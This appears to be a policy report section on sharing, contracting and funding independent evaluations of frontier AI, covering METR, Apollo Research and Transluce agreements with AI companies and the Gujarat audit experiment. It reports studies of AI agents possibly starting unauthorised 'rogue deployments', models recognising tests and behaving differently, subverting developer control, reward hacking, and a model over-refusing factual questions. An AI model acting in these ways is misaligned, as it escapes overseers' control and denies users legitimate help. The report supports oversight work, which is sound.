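Publishing the raw counts helps because the same result can sound quite different depending on how the company expresses it. If 12 of 20 attempts succeed in one group and 5 of 20 in another, the first group has 2.4 times as many successes, but its odds of success (12 to 8, compared with 5 to 15) are 4.5 times as high. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports as its headline figure that novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate. The interval for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and many readers will take it for a ratio of success rates.

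### Who could receive the results

A government can receive details that are too dangerous to publish, and it may be able to act before a model is released. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that a new task force drawn from several US agencies will assess the national-security risks of models before release, and that leading American companies have agreed to submit theirs. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give such bodies their full methods and results, and that the bodies write a public summary for the system card. Without the summary, nobody outside government can tell whether officials read the report or acted on it.

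In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Rivals can use a warning about a new way around safeguards, since the same method may work on their own models. But the public can't see what the members share, and companies outside the forum don't benefit.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept wrong answers rare but made the models less useful. A competitor has the skill to find faults and no reason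 to hide them, but it may have a reason to exaggerate them, and its tests may suit its own models best. Publishing the methods therefore matters as much here as when a company evaluates its own models.

**Other countries' institutes.** Most countries have no frontier developer and depend on the British and American institutes for inside information. Thurnherr recommends sharing standards freely but usually holding back results until a model's release. In Thurnherr's view, sharing helps the institutes that do it, because other institutes can take on part of the work, developers face fewer conflicting demands, and companies find it harder to move to wherever the rules are weakest. The British institute already lets others use Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Thurnherr also warns that if every institute relies on the same tests, they will all miss the same problems.

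**Pooled anonymous reporting.** Companies may be more open if nobody can link a result to them. In 2024 the British institute published results for four leading models without naming them. Readers learned roughly what the best models could do, but buyers couldn't use the results to choose between them, and no company came under pressure to improve.

Anonymity is also hard to maintain among a few companies. Suppose three developers learn that their models comply with an average of 40% of dangerous requests. A developer whose own figure is 20% can work out that its two rivals average 50%. Pooled results are more useful for finding which tests or safeguards fail at every company than for judging a particular one.

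### A tiered scheme

These channels can be combined. Kalkar and colleagues propose that independent verification organisations divide their findings into five tiers:

| Tier | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Full findings, including confidential evidence | The company and the body that oversees the evaluators, plus a regulator or court if the company has to correct something |
| Findings about a particular dispute | The arbitrator or expert panel that settles it |
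| Findings about a particular use of the model | The developer and the business using the model, each without the other's secrets |
| Anonymous findings pooled across evaluations | Standards bodies, certifiers and policymakers |
| A public statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations | Everyone |

The company could respond to the findings, fix problems and ask for a retest, but any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record. An evaluator could conclude that it didn't have enough evidence to judge, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

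In the invented trial, the company and the oversight body would see the participants' conversations with the model. A university that used the model to teach biology would learn how it behaved there, but not how the developer had built its filters. Standards bodies might learn from several such trials that 20 people per group is too few.

The scheme's main practical problem is that it needs an oversight body, an arbitrator and expert panels, and hardly any of these exist yet. A deeper problem is that the public statement must include the overall result but doesn't have to include the evidence for it. An evaluator could still give "no meaningful uplift" as the whole public result, as long as it described what the test covered and its limits.

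### Publishing the evidence or only the verdict

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI systems, evaluators should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, not just a verdict, so that readers can disagree with their conclusions. Cotra, who works with METR on outside investigations, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are vague and nobody has settled how to measure the risk.

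One argument for publication is that companies need to know one another's practices in enough detail to copy them if they are to develop common standards. Sharing such details privately with a competitor is awkward socially and legally, and Cotra says that private schemes have been tried and proved very difficult. Publication avoids some of the antitrust problems. Researchers at AI companies already read rivals' system cards for ideas about training and monitoring, but the cards rarely go into enough detail.

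Cotra also wants scientists outside the industry to take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from faster progress than the companies' employees, so they may weigh safety against speed differently. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator announces only that a company's precautions are adequate, nobody can tell whether its investigation was thorough or friendly.

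Confidential channels are most justified when the evidence would help an attacker, or before a release, when a company might otherwise refuse to share anything. ISED therefore suggests giving developers the details of their models' weaknesses, sharing sensitive findings with trusted governments, and telling the public enough to understand the result but not to repeat the attack.

Cotra's case is stronger for evidence about how a company trains, monitors and restrains its models. Little of this evidence would help someone build a weapon, experts disagree about how to interpret it, and other companies could use it to make their own models safer. The case is also stronger when the company pays the evaluator, because readers then have more reason to doubt a verdict published without evidence. The hardest question is how rivals will react. Cotra wants them to learn from published evidence, but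 Ding's model of safety warnings suggests that they may respond by speeding up. A description of a monitoring system is probably less likely to have that effect than a score showing that a competitor has pulled ahead.

METR's report on the Hugging Face incident shows how much an evaluator can publish even in a sensitive case. It included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code, and Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can. When an evaluator has to withhold more, the independent statement that STREAM calls for is much more useful if it names who saw the withheld evidence and says whether that evidence supports the published conclusion.

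## Agreeing terms with outside evaluators

What an outside evaluator can tell the public depends on an agreement that it usually signs before it has any results. Two equally skilled teams could run the same tests on the same model, and one could publish everything it found while the other could publish only what the company approved. These are the terms that matter most:

- Access: which models the evaluator can test, with or without safeguards, and which data, documents and staff it can consult
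- Time: how long the access lasts, and whether it comes early enough to affect a release
- Choice of questions: whether the evaluator or the company decides what to investigate
- Redaction right: what the company can remove from the evaluator's report
- Veto: whether the company can stop the whole report from coming out
- Notice of redactions: whether the evaluator can tell readers what the company removed and how much it mattered
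- Withdrawal: whether the company can pull out partway through, and whether the evaluator can tell anyone

Access, time and the choice of questions limit what the evaluator can find out. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 sessions inside the company. An evaluator who reads the logs of 300 sessions picked at random has a 26% chance of finding at least one bad session (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Reading 3,000 raises the chance to 95%. But if the company picks the logs, the evaluator could read any number of them without finding a bad one.

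The other terms limit what everyone else finds out. Even without a veto, a company that can remove any confidential fact may leave a conclusion with little to support it. Readers can allow for that if the evaluator tells them what is missing. Otherwise they may mistake a heavily cut report for a complete one.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR tried a new set of terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether the AI agents these companies used internally could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

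Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the joint public report, which none of the four companies could veto. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

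The companies could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until they had approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says a number of interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without mention.

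METR also acknowledged that its reliance on good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It contested relatively few kinds of redaction, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

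These omissions probably matter little to an official who wants to know whether internal AI agents pose a risk across the industry, but an investor or large customer learned almost nothing about which company manages that risk best.

### From visiting to working inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why that isn't enough. A model could do serious harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo adds that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because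 the problem arose much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators are meant to fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, talk directly to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

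In September 2026 Anthropic promised embedded evaluators "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also jointly pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described there, the pledge settles none of the terms listed above. A company could keep it by giving a large team free access to its offices for a year, or by hiring a consultant to test a finished model for a week. The individual agreements therefore matter much more than the Accord.

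### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) instead emphasises that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Both descriptions are accurate, and METR's next major report showed how much a company can remove without a veto.

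METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. The work began in August, two months before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says it took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

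Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. That is a reasonable concern given Ding's model, in which rivals speed up when they hear a warning, but outsiders can't judge how much of the removed material would have helped competitors.

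METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It disclosed this at the top of the report, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This right has limits, because some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

The public evidence supports a weaker conclusion than METR's. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A sceptic with only these numbers could reasonably think that progress has barely sped up. METR also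 says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra wants other experts to see the evidence for themselves in such cases, but the redactions prevent this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. Mowshowitz also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full evidence without revealing it to competitors, provided the legislators kept it confidential.

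METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

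The difference matters because the size of the speed-up affects whether Anthropic has reached an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Readers could not have worked this out from the public version alone.

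### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would be able to detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
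- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it wants to know how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.

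OpenAI says it will give these assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. The resources include source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord but didn't mention the pledge.

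A narrow scope can still be a good one. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and access that OpenAI has agreed to, and a few people may learn more from studying one run thoroughly than from skimming a whole company. The worst problem may lie outside the agreed scope, though choosing the largest run makes that somewhat less likely.

Apollo Research's publication terms with OpenAI are unusually clear. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency"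 and treats it as essential to the agreement.

The most unusual rule is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule makes sense because one engineer may be wrong about what the company does, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that an outsider can get only by working inside. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. Without that permission, the rule would be much worse, because OpenAI could refuse without readers knowing.

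Goodfire's agreement does less to inform the public because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. According to a report in The Information that he cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an independent check in the way Apollo's is.

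The table compares the best-documented agreements.

| Term | METR with four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best internal models with raw reasoning, and private information about capabilities, use and monitoring | Internal research data and about fifteen interviews | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
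| Time | Four-week assessment window | Eleven weeks | Four months |
| Question | Could internal AI agents run without permission? | How much is AI speeding up research? | Do models try to subvert control? |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information about the company | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| Veto | None over the joint report | None | None over unfavourable findings, but staff statements need confirmation |
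| Notice of redactions | Only those METR judged highly relevant | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions, and which confirmations OpenAI declined |
| Withdrawal | Silent, until the company approved its information | Access depends on Anthropic's continued consent | Voluntary pilot with a planned end |

### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

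Companies and evaluators negotiated each of these agreements separately, which puts evaluators in a weak position. If one evaluator refuses a veto, the company can look for another that will accept it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has tried to prevent this with a shared standard, AEF-1. The standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations.

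An evaluation needs sufficient access, freedom to publish, and disclosure of the conditions under which it was done. A team that sees everything but needs the company's permission to publish isn't independent. A team with complete editorial freedom but only a few hours with the finished model will have little to report. If readers don't know the conditions, they can't tell either of these from a thorough investigation. A minimum standard works best if most credible evaluators hold to it, because a company then has to choose between acceptable terms and no credible evaluation. The standard doesn't settle how embedded evaluators should work, since embedding goes well beyond the minimum.

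*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, grades evaluations above the minimum using four AI Assurance Levels, which are based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At higher levels, they examine the company as a whole, see more confidential information and rely less on its claims. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and strong enough to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

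The levels are useful because they indicate how hard it would be for a company to cheat, which the word "independent" does not. METR said the practices it used in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. The agreements of late 2026 go much deeper, but they are still far from AAL-4 because the evaluators depend on the companies to show them the right models and records.

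### Testing without revealing secrets

Some disputes over access arise because each side has something to hide from the other. The company doesn't want anyone to copy its model, and the evaluator doesn't want its questions to leak into the model's training data. A secure enclave can protect both. This is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs an agreed program and hides the data inside even from the machine's owner. A test could work like this:

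1. Both sides inspect the testing program and agree on what it may reveal, such as the overall score.
2. The hardware issues a signed certificate, which proves that it is running exactly that program.
3. The company sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. The program decrypts them inside the enclave, asks the questions, marks the answers and releases only the score.

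An evaluator that receives only the kinds of results both sides agreed to share can still learn secrets by making repeated requests. Suppose an evaluator may not read customers' conversations but may count how many customers asked about hacking. If the count is 150 for all customers and 149 without one named customer, the evaluator knows that this customer asked about hacking. The two sides therefore have to limit how many counts the evaluator can request or add small random errors to the results.

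A company can also prove that it set its danger threshold before a test without revealing the threshold in advance. It writes down the threshold, adds a long random code, and puts the text through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string that is practically unique to it. The company gives the string to the evaluator before the test and releases the full text afterwards, so anyone can check that the text produces the same string. The random code is needed because a threshold set as a whole-number percentage has only 101 possible values, and without the code the evaluator could hash each one to see which matched.

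These methods suit tests with fixed questions and clear answers. Unless somebody checks, a company can also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. The methods would have helped little with METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the evidence itself was confidential and came partly from interviews. Using an enclave would not have let METR publish that evidence while keeping it confidential.

### Strict terms or more companies

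An evaluator can usually get more companies to take part by asking less of them. METR offered the silent exit in its pilot partly because it needed to keep good relations with the companies. A simple calculation shows the possible downside of such an offer.

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that an evaluation will go badly. It gains B from a good report and loses L from a bad one. If leaving early is public and looks as bad as a bad report, the company will take part only if

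(1 − p) × B > p × L

A company that sees a 20% chance of a bad report will take part if that report would hurt it less than four times as much as a good one would help. If the company can withdraw without public notice, a bad result does it almost no harm, so it has every reason to join and then to leave if the result is bad.

Suppose there are ten such companies, and half would accept the strict terms. The public can then expect four good reports and one bad one. With a silent exit, all ten join, the two with bad results leave, and the public gets eight good reports and no warnings. The softer terms therefore produce more reports but hide the bad results, which are the most important. They may still do some good, since all ten companies learn privately about their own weaknesses.

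METR's pilot worked out better than this, because METR did publish an uncomfortable conclusion. Pooling the findings probably helped, since a company has less reason to withdraw over a finding that applies to all four participants than over one that names it alone. But pooling also meant that readers couldn't compare the companies.

Soft terms may also be a first step towards stricter ones. METR at first needed approval for some reports, then ran a pilot in which companies had no veto but could withdraw silently, and later gained the right to disclose when its findings depend on redacted evidence. Companies agreed to these changes within a short period, without a law requiring them.

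Companies have removed more from evaluators' reports as they have given evaluators more access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said that none of them affected the conclusions. A year later, METR saw far more at Anthropic and had to leave out most of what it had found most informative. Evaluators with deeper access find more that a company has good reason to protect, so the public doesn't necessarily learn more when access improves.

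An evaluator that has to make concessions should therefore consider what readers would lose from each one. They may lose little if the evaluator removes a training technique that rivals could copy, as long as the conclusion stays and readers know that something is missing. They lose far more if the evaluator agrees to keep quiet about redactions, or to withdraw without saying so publicly. Those terms usually protect hardly any secrets, so a company that insists on either is mostly protecting its reputation.

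### Whether evaluators can judge freely

Good terms don't help much if evaluators are reluctant to use them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the legal standards of independence for accountants.

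METR's record is the best reply to the suggestion that its people are unwilling to embarrass Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. After Gyges wrote in September, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works with METR, went further and wrote publicly that it looked as if the company had already crossed it.

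That record doesn't show what METR chose not to publish, however, and METR's account of the pilot confirms that it withheld something. Friendship may also bias an evaluator without leading them to suppress a finding, for instance by making them more willing to accept an innocent explanation. Anthropic's conditions bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally, but they cover friendships less fully. Excluding everyone with social ties would be hard, because many people who understand frontier models have worked with the people who build them. Evaluators could still keep staff with the closest ties off a particular assessment, and say publicly that they have done so.

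Another objection is that an evaluator's presence makes a company look safer than the evaluation justifies. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and calls the arrangement a fig leaf. METR has said that it doesn't want to "safety-wash" companies, and it has tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees every laboratory and would tell the public about anything worrying. It has also argued that companies' willingness to share information is a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. That argument was stronger when companies shared little. Now that some are sharing more, a team of two and a half people for eleven weeks looks small. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the October agreement that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access.

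The hardest objection to answer is that companies can revoke evaluators' access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This power affects evaluators even if companies never threaten to use it. METR admitted that it avoided some disputes during a pilot to protect its working relationships, which is good evidence of this effect because no company is known to have threatened anything.

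Short of a law, the most practical remedy is to make withdrawal public. When an American listed company dismisses its financial auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose any important recent disagreements with the auditor. An AI company could accept the same rule in its contract with an evaluator, which would leave it free to end the arrangement but require it to announce that it had done so.

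## Paying for independent evaluation

Even an evaluator that has good access and faces no veto has to pay its staff. The money can come from the company it is evaluating, donors, a fund that many companies pay into, or a government. Each source gives someone a way to influence the results.

### When the company chooses and pays

A company that can choose its evaluator will tend to get a lenient one, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would rate the same model's risk at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 out of 100 because they make different but reasonable assumptions. A company that knows their habits can hire the one that would give a 40, which is 10 points below the average. The other four will notice, and if they want work next year, they have a reason to make milder assumptions or to put less effort into elicitation, which also saves them money.

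Credit ratings went wrong in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and as Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

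Reputation gives evaluators a reason to be strict, since a report from an evaluator known to be lenient persuades few people. But that incentive didn't stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from overlooking signs of fraud at the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that Andersen was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

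Some AI evaluators accept company money under rules meant to protect their independence. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo also refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but a client that dislikes a report can still hire another evaluator next time. The yearly audits that Illinois will require have the same weakness, because the developer must "retain" the auditor under the text quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

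### Living on donations

METR avoids this problem by refusing payment from AI companies. It also can't accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Most of its income comes from other donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Developers could still make METR's work more expensive by withdrawing the free model access they give it.

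METR refuses company money, but according to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's list of supporters includes more than a dozen foundations, pooled funds and individuals, as well as AISI, but gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether two or three of them provide most of the money. Few evaluators could raise that much, and a small group of funders supports much of the field. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face incident, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

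Donors can lose interest or change priorities, and their wealth may depend on the companies that evaluators are supposed to check. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI fortunes would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. If a donor held $10 billion of AI shares and gave away 5% of their value each year, a damning safety report that halved the share price would reduce the donor's yearly giving from $500 million to $250 million. An evaluator funded this way has a small interest in the industry's success, even if it takes no money from developers.

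### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

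Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had five features:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central pool:** the auditor's fee came from money raised for the study, not from the plant.
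- **Fixed fee:** each audit paid 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher readings for plants in the new one. The change therefore seems to come from better incentives rather than better auditors.

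The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate figures. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Because the researchers introduced the features as a package, they couldn't measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for instance if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

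3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that after the experiment, Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but by 2019 it still hadn't started the on-site back-checks. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or resistance from existing auditors. Two other states studied the scheme and changed nothing. The experiment is good evidence for the full package, but not for the version Gujarat adopted.

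AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in ways that make the results hard to transfer:

- Two competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same chimney. Two competent AI evaluators may disagree because one elicited more from the model, so a mismatch doesn't show that either was careless or dishonest.
- Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with similar skills. Random assignment makes little sense if only two or three teams can test a model's knowledge of virology. A draw among qualified teams would still be better than letting the company pick.
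- An AI evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, but these give the two sides more time to grow close.
- Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. A more truthful evaluation may change little if nobody can penalise the developer.

Back-checks are probably the most useful part to copy. A second team, given the same model, tools and budget, could repeat part of an evaluation without knowing the first team's result, and then compare the two results.

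### Putting the money in a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an AI Assessment Fund, rather than the companies, choose and pay evaluators. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 this would have been between $10 million and $50 million per company, comparable to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, approve evaluators and rotate them between companies. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report attempted interference.

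One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money. That would be quick, but a company could stop contributing after an unfavorable report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on removing posts, illustrates the risk. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for periodic top-ups.

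Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their scheme would work like this:

1. A law requires companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems need.
2. A fund administrator, in whose governance neither companies nor evaluators have any part, collects the money. A public body approves its budget and fees, and an outside auditor checks its accounts every year.
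3. Qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first judges their competence and security, and compares costs only among those that pass.
4. The company can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays at agreed milestones if certified staff did the work and followed the plan. The fee doesn't depend on how many failures they find.

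Compulsory fees have precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products since 1992, and listed companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors.

The scheme resembles the Gujarat experiment but differs in two ways. First, bidding brings back some of the price competition that had driven Gujarat's fees below the cost of honest work. The committee would therefore need to reject implausibly cheap plans. Second, the scheme pays evaluators for following a plan, not for being accurate. Adding an accuracy bonus would not break the rule against paying more for finding more failures, because Gujarat's auditors lost money whether their results were above or below the back-check's.

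### A levy with numbers

Suppose a government charges developers 0.05% of their yearly spending on AI above $1 billion:

contribution = 0.0005 × (AI spending − $1 billion)

Five invented companies would pay the following amounts.

| Company | AI spending | Contribution | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $81 billion | $40 million | 67% |
| B | $31 billion | $15 million | 25% |
| C | $9 billion | $4 million | 7% |
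| D | $3 billion | $1 million | 2% |
| E | $200 million | Nothing | 0% |

The total is $60 million. Exempting the first $1 billion costs the fund only about $2 million and spares small developers entirely. The levy should count rented computing power as well as capital spending, because otherwise a developer that rents all its chips would pay almost nothing.

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the money into five accounts. The amounts here are invented.

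| Account | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations | $30 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat evaluations, incident investigations and retests | $12 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Open grants for reusable methods, training and proficiency tests | $9 million |
| Public reporting | Combined findings from many evaluations | $3 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, financial audits and appeals | $6 million |

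Evaluations have no standard price, but staff time gives a rough estimate of their cost. The figures here assume that a full-time evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing power, security and overheads. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which took two and a half people eleven weeks, would then cost about $260,000. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which took six people four months, would cost $1 million. Each year, the core account could pay for 30 projects the size of Apollo's or about 110 the size of METR's.

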